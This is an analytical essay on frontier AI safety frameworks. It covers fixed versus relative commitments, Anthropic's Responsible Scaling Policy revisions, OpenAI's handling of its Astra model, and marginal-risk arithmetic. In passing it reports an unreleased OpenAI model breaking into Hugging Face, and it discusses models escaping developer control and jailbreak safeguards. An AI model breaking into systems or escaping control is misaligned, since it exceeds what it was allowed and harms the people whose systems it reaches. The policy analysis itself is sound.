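# Relative and absolute standards in frontier AI safety commitments

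## What fixed and relative safety commitments are

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, explains how it will assess those models for catastrophic risks and limit the risks it finds. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out large cyberattacks or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Governments have since built on the idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes these company documents as among the foundations of AI law in California, New York and the European Union.

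A safety commitment sets an absolute, or fixed, standard if the level of safety it requires does not depend on other developers' practices or products, and a relative standard if it does. For example, a promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below some number sets a fixed standard. A developer sets a relative standard if it promises to be as careful as its most careful rival, or if it reserves the right to relax its precautions when a rival is reckless. A developer's safety framework can include both kinds of standard.

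### Who publishes frameworks, and what goes into one

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change, counts twelve developers that had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The frameworks have different titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They also keep changing. Anthropic's reached its ninth version in July 2026, and a month later *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own. None of the twelve developers is Chinese, so any standard that depends on rivals has to account for some that have published nothing to compare with.

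Most frameworks have four parts: a threat, a capability threshold, safeguards and a decision rule. For biological weapons, the threat is that a person with little training uses a model to make one. The capability threshold is the level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places it at models that could significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Safeguards, also called mitigations, are measures that reduce the risk. Anthropic's include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, access controls, bounties for people who find ways around the filters, and security for the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could run them without any filters.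 The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk.

The decision rule sets out what a developer must do if tests show that a model has a given capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments". According to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At its "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In September 2026 the company applied this rule to a model named Astra, which with the right tools could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes it as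 the first model the company had designated Critical.

Frameworks also tend to be less complete in their decision rules. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve, but conditions for halting deployment in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Five of the largest developers have since published fuller versions, which still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the median framework at about a third of the marks that a company could earn by copying every leading practice already in use among its peers. Its main criticism was that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company would decide.

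### The Seoul commitments

Many developers published these frameworks because they had promised to. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. Seven of the twelve developers on Zhu's list published their first framework in February 2025, the month of that summit. Others missed the deadline, and at the end of 2025 six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no framework listed in METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

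Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each signatory commits to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It continues to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguards can keep the risk below them, it commits not to develop or deploy the model.

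That is a fixed standard in form, because the rule makes no exception for what anyone else is doing. But it is soft, because each company chooses its own thresholds and may define them by capabilities, estimates of risk or "other relevant risk factors", a phrase broad enough to include a rival's conduct. The signatories also affirmed that they would implement "current best practices", which change as the industry changes.

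### What a fixed standard fixes

Two developers can make safety commitments that don't depend on what their rivals do, yet hold different things constant. One might fix a level of residual risk, while another might fix a list of safeguards or a procedure. Some invented numbers help show how a fixed list differs from a fixed level of risk.

A hypothetical developer, Alder, faces 1,000 serious attempts a year to get weapons help from its model. Its safeguards stop 99 percent of them, so ten get through, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. The residual risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year. Alder then trains a better model that is ten times as useful to an attacker, and uses the same safeguards. Ten attempts still get through, but each now has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, so the residual risk rises to 1 in 1,000. Alder has broken any promise to hold risk at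 1 in 10,000, even though it has kept any promise about which safeguards it uses. To bring the risk back down to 1 in 10,000, it would have to stop 99.9 percent of attempts.

An outsider can check a list of required controls, but nobody can directly measure a risk such as 1 in 10,000 in a real model. Early versions of Anthropic's safety policy attached such lists to numbered "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic now considers them "overly rigid" for future models, though it still promises to maintain or improve its current controls, known as ASL-3, whatever other companies do. Companies can also use a test score in place of a risk estimate. One of xAI's criteria for release was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie. Zhu records that in June 2026 xAI replaced this threshold with a qualitative judgement about whether risks are acceptable.

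Procedures are even easier to set as fixed commitments. Since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has required a Risk Report, a public assessment of the risks of its models, every three to six months. The voluntary pledge that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House in September 2026 also centres on procedures, namely independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A developer can follow a procedure exactly and still release a dangerous model, but the procedure makes it harder to do so without senior people having looked at the danger.

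A company can rewrite a fixed standard whenever it likes, because "fixed" means only that the standard does not depend on what rivals do. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions, and classed 230 of them (75 percent) as weakening the commitment, removing it, or moving it to a companion document or a non-binding section. Zhu coded the changes with help from language models and without a second human coder, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain.

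### The collective action problem

The usual reason for tying safety commitments to what rivals do is a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but the result is one that none of them wanted. Suppose Alder has a single competitor, Birch, and each can either be fast or be careful, which takes months longer. Alder values the outcome at 3 if both are careful, 2 if only Birch is careful, 1 if both are fast, and 0 if only Alder is careful. In the last case, Alder loses customers and influence, and the world gets Birch's unsafe model anyway. Birch values the outcomes the same way, with the roles reversed.

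Both would like to be careful together. But if Alder expects Birch to be fast, it does better by being fast too (1 against 0). Let p be the probability Alder assigns to Birch being careful. Being careful is then worth 3p to Alder, and being fast is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Alder therefore does better by being careful only when p is above one half. Two developers who both prefer caution will race if each thinks the other is more likely than not to be fast.

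That suspicion is hard to dispel because the available information is poor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the leading companies' frameworks, observes that thresholds often can't be compared or audited, so a company can claim to meet commitments much like its competitors' while justifying whatever deployment speed it has chosen.

If pulling ahead of a careful Birch were worth 4 to Alder instead of 2, Alder would do better by choosing speed whatever Birch did, and trust alone would not help. Game theorists call this version the prisoner's dilemma and the earlier one an assurance game. A binding promise can still lead both to choose care. If Alder commits to be careful exactly when Birch is, Birch can no longer race ahead of a careful Alder, so it gets 3 for care or 1 for speed. This works only if Alder can see what Birch is doing and keeps its word even when breaking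 it would get it 4.

Anthropic says it abandoned the unilateral approach of its earlier policy because of the collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. It is easy to believe that a lone careful developer would fall behind, but harder to establish that the public would be worse off as a result, since that depends on what the developer would have done with its position and how much danger its own models would have added.

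### Three ways to depend on a rival

A matching commitment is a promise to meet or exceed rivals' safeguards, and it raises safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a modest one. If the company has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and it could do the same at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up. A matching commitment never requires a developer to weaken its safeguards, but it requires less if the rival weakens its own.

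An adjustment clause lets a developer lower its own safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Anthropic's policy before 2026 had one in a footnote, which Williams and Freund call an "escape clause." It allowed but did not require Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if other developers take a stated action, such as pausing. Anthropic's current policy includes one. If every competitor that has or will soon have a "highly capable" model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will meet or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and will delay its own models until it does. The commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that argument.

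Adjustment clauses usually rest on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what would exist anyway because of other developers' systems. If attackers whom Alder turns away can go to Birch, Alder's release may add little danger, however large its residual risk looks on its own. Marginal risk has to be measured against a baseline state of the world. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* says that OpenAI uses this concept to make its risk assessment depend on the behaviour of others.

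A standard can use a baseline and still be fixed. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021, and a rival's new release cannot change that baseline. Google DeepMind similarly compares against a world without generative AI. Meta's 2025 framework is less clear-cut. It set thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and whether a model's help is unique may well depend on what competitors offer.

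### One release decision under each commitment

Alder's safeguards for its new model stop 99 percent of attempts, which leaves a residual risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Three more months of work would cut that risk to 1 in 10,000. Birch already sells a comparable model. The table shows Alder's decision under six commitments if Birch is lax (it stops 90 percent of attempts, for a risk of 1 in 100), if Birch is strict (99.95 percent, or 1 in 20,000), and if Alder cannot tell which.

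| Alder's commitment | Birch is lax | Birch is strict | Alder cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk: stay at or below 1 in 10,000 | Wait three months | Wait three months | Wait three months |
| Fixed list: keep the present safeguards | Release | Release | Release |
| Fixed procedure: publish a risk assessment and get board approval | Release after approval | Release after approval | Release after approval |
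| Matching commitment: be at least as safe as Birch | Release | Wait until safeguards stop 99.95 percent | Release |
| Fixed risk with an adjustment clause | May release now | Wait three months | Wait three months |
| Conditional commitment: stay at or below 1 in 10,000 if Birch does | Release | Wait three months | Release |

Only the plain fixed risk level holds Alder back when Birch is lax. If Birch is strict, the matching commitment is the most demanding of the six, and the adjustment clause doesn't change the result. An outsider who watched Alder only while its rivals behaved well couldn't tell from its conduct that the clause existed.

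The adjustment clause and the conditional commitment require the same safeguards when Alder knows what Birch is doing, and differ only when it does not. Under the adjustment clause, Alder starts with strong safeguards and needs evidence that a rival is lax before it can relax them, while under the conditional commitment it starts with weaker ones and needs to do more only if it has evidence that a rival is careful. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as this kind of change, from a high starting point that the company could lower to a low one that it would raise. The starting point will often determine which safeguards apply, because Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which scenario it is in.

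## Commitments set at a fixed level of risk

From September 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the most prominent attempt to hold a frontier developer to a fixed standard. Under versions 1.0 to 2.2, Anthropic had to wait if a model reached a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Apart from exceptions for emergencies and, later, for reckless rivals, Anthropic's obligations hardly depended on what other companies did.

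### Thresholds, tests and pauses

Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, Anthropic's main model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could gather resources and copy itself without human help. A catastrophe meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

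A developer can overshoot a threshold because a model keeps improving between tests. Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to have its tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the trigger in one test and its effective compute would quadruple before the next, so Anthropic would catch it at about two thirds of the danger level. With tests only after every eightfold increase, the model could end up about a third past that level. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, since fine-tuning can improve a model without much extra compute.

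If a model triggered a test and the next level's protections against theft were ready, Anthropic could apply them and continue training. Otherwise it had to pause and work out whether the test had been set too cautiously. If the danger was real, training could not resume until the company had defined the next safety level and put its protections in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

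Versions 2.0 to 2.2, which began in October 2024, put the burden of proof on Anthropic. It had to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or otherwise treat the model as having crossed it. The case had to cover the most likely threats and include tests on versions of the model without safety training, since a thief could remove that training. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. If the required safeguards weren't ready, they could approve quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some responses or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those were also inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. Anthropic would also pause training on any new model at least as capable until the company's security was good enough.

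Anthropic's commitments changed between versions of its policy. In 2023 the company announced that it would write its ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3. Version 2.2 described abilities that would require ASL-4 but loosened the deadline for the safeguards, leaving them to a future update before the company trained or deployed a model that needed them. The maximum time between checks for fine-tuning gains rose from three months to six. In May 2025, as the company was about to apply ASL-3 for the first time, the essay *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticised it for weakening the policy.

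OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar structure, with two main thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. The table compares some thresholds in the two companies' 2025 policies.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Apply ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
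| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Apply ASL-4 safeguards (not yet written) |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | Apply ASL-3 security and make a written case that it has reduced the risk from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | Apply at least ASL-4 security (not yet written) |
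| OpenAI, High cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically | Apply High-level security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack | Halt further development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards |
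| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Do AI research better than people, or make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards |

### How much risk is "acceptable"?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies contain many numbers, but none sets a limit on risk. Anthropic promised to keep risks at "acceptable levels" without giving a probability, and said it had weighed the benefits of frontier models as well as the dangers when choosing its safeguards. OpenAI defines severe harm by its size, which is close to the size in Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, but not by its likelihood. xAI's former limit on dishonesty applied only to a test score.

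If Alder, the hypothetical developer, had promised only to keep risk "acceptable", it could release its new model immediately or spend three more months making it safer, and either way no outsider could show that it had broken its promise.

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice. The group considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other developers' deployments. So although the High and Critical thresholds are fixed, the level of safety they lead to can depend partly on what other developers do, even before OpenAI invokes its separate adjustment clause.

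OpenAI had to apply this wording in August 2026 to Astra, the first model it designated Critical. The framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified Critical-level safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities, was bringing in stricter security controls, and was pausing only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Less than four weeks later, it judged the risk sufficiently minimised for release. Part of its evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests (attempts to get past its safeguards), compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. OpenAI also added monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. The decision may well have been right, but the framework sets no refusal rate or level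 of risk that an outsider could compare with 91.5 percent.

### Why fix a standard at all?

One company's harm does not shrink because another company is also causing harm. Suppose Alder and Birch each run a 1 in 100 chance per year of losing control of a model, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99 percent, so Alder adds 0.99 percentage points to the total risk. If Birch instead runs a 1 in 10 chance, the total is 10.9 percent and Alder still adds 0.9 points, so Birch's recklessness excuses almost none of Alder's. The argument is weaker for misuse, because attackers whom Alder blocks can switch to Birch's model.

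Anthropic accepted this reasoning in 2023 and applied it to misuse too. A footnote in version 1.0 allowed the company to lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not if the information was easier to find because of other companies' language models. Anthropic said this exception was meant to avoid a "race to the bottom". Version 2.2 was less clear. One of its tests for ASL-3 safeguards was whether attackers could get help that greatly increased their abilities "relative to other available tools", and that wording did not exclude rivals' models.

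A fixed line is also easier for outsiders to check, since they only need information about one company. Under version 1.0, they could check whether a model had completed half of the listed tasks. To check a promise to be as safe as Birch, they would also need to know about Birch's safeguards, many of which are confidential. But this advantage depends on the line being clear. It's much harder to say whether a model can do everything an entry-level researcher does, and harder still to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

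Fixed commitments can also help a company resist commercial pressure. It can think more clearly about what would justify a delay before it has a finished model, impatient customers and a competitor's launch date to worry about. If it has published its answer, employees who want to wait can point to it. Anthropic emphasized its commitment at the time. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's call for such policies, described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect.

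### ASL-3 in May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the policy's first big test. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had improved somewhat on tests related to biological weapons, so the company decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model whether or not it had established that they were necessary. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. These results did not prove that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

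The safeguards against misuse focused on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its protections. Making a biological weapon is a long process with many points of failure, so an attacker would need a lot of help over time. Anthropic's main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that checked users' messages and Claude's responses and blocked dangerous material as it appeared. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also used slower monitoring to find what the classifiers missed, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and aimed to strengthen the classifiers against new jailbreaks within days or weeks.

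Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls that the company put in place to protect model weights. They included a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a limit on how quickly data could leave the systems that held them. Such a limit makes a large model slow to steal. In a hypothetical case, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second but nearly four months at 100 kilobytes a second, which would give defenders much longer to notice.

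Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect the same month, did not require protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model weights. Anthropic also kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Holden Karnofsky has given the best account of how the commitment worked inside the company. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like the policy, because many teams had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who should get exemptions, and partner companies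 had to run the same checks. Most of these people had other priorities, but a public goal backed by the leadership got them to do the work. Publishing a report on the safeguards also helped, because anyone who wanted to weaken a safeguard knew that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

Karnofsky was arguing for replacing the policy when he wrote this, so his praise for it carries some weight. He was less sure about security, where the policy increased investment but he worried that the focus on model weights had drawn effort away from duller improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack. He was also unsure whether the work on jailbreaks had been worth the attention it received.

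### Karnofsky's case against fixed commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause on its own if necessary to keep risk low, and Karnofsky published a long personal defence of the change. He is an interested party, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and some critics raised the financial conflict. But his is the most detailed account of working under a fixed standard.

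He argued that people had misread the policy as a promise to pause whatever rivals did, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. He said the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that a large voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Version 1.0 supports the critic, because in it Anthropic put the commitment to pause in bold type and predicted that most updates would be incremental. But Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through, so a determined insider could change the promise, though not easily.

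Karnofsky's main practical complaint was that the next set of safeguards was out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers by then. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels for model weights by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and many insiders, level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states' highest-priority operations. RAND judged level 5 impossible at present and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way for Anthropic to secure its weights against states in time unless it paused, perhaps for years, or restricted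 its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

A fixed standard is supposed to cause a delay when safeguards are late. In 2023 Anthropic warned that higher safety levels might need research breakthroughs, and promised to pause if it fell behind. It's also unclear that the policy was impossible to meet. Anthropic never wrote its ASL-4 security standard, and "state-level adversaries" could have meant RAND's security level 4. Version 2.2 of the policy described the required safeguards as achievable with enough investment and planning. Critics said they had expected the company to adjust particular safeguards as it learned more, not to abandon the rule tying safeguards to capabilities.

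Karnofsky's observations about motivation are harder to dismiss. Staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3 because they could see how to reach it. For ASL-4, they seemed to have to choose between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements that would fall short. He concluded that a target should be ambitious but achievable. This is reasonable advice for getting the most out of a security team, but a target chosen because a company can reach it may leave the public facing a large risk.

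He also described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track. Admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a very damaging pause. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, so his account is evidence of a temptation, not of a false report. It is consistent with what happened with ASL-3, where the company readily resolved doubts about its model in favor of caution, and doing so required some classifiers and security work rather than a pause.

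The pressure arose because the people who judged whether a model had crossed a threshold also ran the company that would suffer if it had. A developer could address this by having an independent body make the judgement, while still pausing automatically if a threshold is crossed. Anthropic instead kept making the judgement itself and dropped the automatic pause. Its new Risk Reports describe the level of risk without triggering one. Karnofsky is probably right that this makes candour easier, but it also means that Anthropic can report a high risk without having to pause.

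Karnofsky's most original point is that a company can be in a "grey zone" where it can't show that risk is low but also can't show that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that Opus 4's weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the evidence about Alder's model fits any yearly risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, Alder can't show that it meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, so it has to stop. But it can't show a government that it exceeds the limit either, so it has little chance of persuading anyone to stop Birch. Karnofsky expected a company that paused in this position to look alarmist and its rivals to benefit.

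Anthropic had foreseen at least part of this. In a footnote to version 2.2, it warned that there might be a substantial period in which it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule it out, and said that it would then apply the stronger safeguards. That is a good rule when caution means running classifiers, but it is much more burdensome when caution means years without a new model. The policy did not distinguish between the two cases.

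Critics thought Karnofsky was too quick to treat political support as outside a company's control. They argued that more people might support a pause if Anthropic's leaders told the public that one was possible and desirable. Another worried that if no company promised to show that its risks were low, releasing models without such proof would become normal. Karnofsky agreed that the world could not leave safety to the companies, and said he had hoped for stronger regulation. He doubted that any law close to passing would require a pause, but one reply pointed out that the European Union's code of practice already tells developers to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

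Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the company's newest models intended for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28.

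The case is modest evidence against the prediction. The threshold was not the only reason for the slowdown, because OpenAI was also reacting to another of its unreleased models breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported training delays of weeks, whereas Karnofsky was mainly worried about a pause that could last years. OpenAI also announced its rewrite of the framework in the same post.

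## How a developer's marginal contribution to risk is calculated

A developer's marginal risk is the total risk with that developer in the market minus the total risk without it. Only one of these situations occurs, so the calculation always involves guessing what rivals and attackers would have done in the other.

The sum is easiest when the developers' risks are independent, meaning that a disaster at one company makes a disaster at another neither more nor less likely. Let r_i be the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe in a given year. It avoids one with probability 1 − r_i, and multiplying those terms together for all the developers (the symbol ∏ means "multiply") gives the chance that they all avoid one. The total risk R is what remains:

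R = 1 − ∏(1 − r_i)

Developer i's marginal risk is the total risk from all developers minus the total recalculated with i left out of the product. This simplifies to r_i × (1 − S), where r_i is developer i's own risk and S is the total risk from everyone else. A developer's marginal risk is therefore its own risk multiplied by the chance that nobody else causes a catastrophe that year.

### Five separate risks

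Suppose Alder is one of five developers, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90.4 percent, so the total risk is about 9.6 percent. Without Alder, it would be about 7.8 percent. Alder's marginal risk is the difference, about 1.8 percentage points, which is only slightly less than the 2 percent it would pose alone. It would fall to 1 point only if the other four had a combined 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

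The essay *marginal risk is bs* criticizes the concept with the example of a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic every month. It asks whether a second, equally careless laboratory would make the risk from the first acceptable. It obviously would not, and the marginal calculation gives the same answer, because the second laboratory adds nearly as much danger as it would alone. The example is therefore a stronger objection to people who misuse the term than to the calculation itself.

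Biologists sometimes judge a laboratory's risk by how much it adds to the risk already posed by others. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) mention that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more to be fairly low. They also note that biosecurity research, unlike frontier AI, is strictly regulated.

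The formula can even understate a developer's contribution to risk. Williams and colleagues point out that models which escaped from different companies might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, in which case a second reckless developer would add more risk than it would pose alone. Harm from everyday accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, grows with the number of people exposed, and a rival's careless product does not reduce the risk that Alder's product poses to its own users.

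### When one weak model is enough

Misuse can work differently. Suppose an attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, and all five developers offer one. The chance of a catastrophic attack is 10 percent a year as long as any of the five models is available, and zero otherwise. If Alder withdraws its model, the attacker uses Birch's and the risk stays at 10 percent. Alder's marginal risk is therefore zero, and the same is true of the other four developers. Each can truthfully call its own marginal contribution negligible, even though the five together account for the entire 10 percent risk to the public.

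If the developers fixed their safeguards one at a time, the first four fixes would not reduce the risk and the fifth would reduce it by all ten points. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who has breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

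A developer's marginal risk is exactly zero only if attackers know about the other weak models, can switch to them easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two assumptions questionable and the last unlikely, since models with different strengths may do more damage in combination. If a tenth of the danger in the example came from people who would use Alder's model or none at all, Alder's marginal risk would be 1 point, which is well below 10 but hard to call negligible.

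Accidents can also resemble the misuse case. Suppose all five developers use the same training method, and it has a 2 percent chance of failing in all their models at once. The total risk is then 2 percent with or without Alder. The critic accepted that real developers' risks are correlated in this way because the companies use similar technology.

The critic had also estimated that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be between a third and a tenth of the total. A reader replied with a counterexample in which three developers race to build an AI that could kill everyone. Each has an 80 percent chance of building one, only the first to do so matters, and that developer's system has a 10 percent chance of being safe. The total risk is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or 89.3 percent. With two developers it is 86.4 percent, and with one it is 72 percent. Most of the risk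 comes from having even one such developer, yet each of the three can say that it adds less than 3 percentage points. The critic conceded that the estimate had been too simple, though it is more accurate when risks are small.

| Case | Total risk | Total without one developer | Marginal risk of one developer | All the marginal risks added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate risks of 2 percent | 9.6% | 7.8% | 1.8 points | 9.2 points |
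| Five weakly guarded models, any one of which will do | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Five models with a 2 percent chance of the same flaw | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Three developers in a race that only the first decides | 89.3% | 86.4% | 2.9 points | 8.6 points |

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides a total into shares that add up to it. Each party's share is its contribution averaged over every order in which the parties could have arrived. Each developer's share is 2 points in the misuse case and about 30 in the race. These shares are a reasonable guide to responsibility but, unlike marginal risk, they don't show how much the risk would change if Alder stopped.

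Meta built the misuse problem into its test of what a model would "uniquely enable". Under its February 2025 framework, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If Meta's were one of the five weakly guarded models, it would not reach the threshold, since the attacker could use the other four. If Meta's were the only such model, it would reach the threshold, but only until a rival released an equivalent. It is unclear how Meta applied the test, and the wording may have changed, since in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed Meta among the companies that had weakened or voided pledges to pause. OpenAI considers rivals later, when deciding whether it may relax the safeguards on a model that has already crossed a threshold.

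### Choosing a baseline

Marginal risk also depends on what a developer compares its model with. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack would be 1.0 percent without AI and is 1.6 percent with today's public models. Alder expects its rivals' next models to raise the chance to 1.9 percent, and its own new model to raise it further to 2.0 percent. Alder's marginal risk is then 1.0 percentage point compared with a world without AI, and 0.1 points compared with the models it expects from rivals. Compared with today's public models, it is 0.4 points, assuming Alder's model would also raise the chance to 2.0 percent if released before its rivals' models.

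 The model is the same in all three comparisons.

In a laboratory trial, researchers give one group of novices the new model, withhold it from a control group, and compare how well each does. The baseline is whatever the control group may use. If that is only a search engine, the trial compares the model with a world without AI. The same model will look less dangerous if the control group can also use recently released chatbots.

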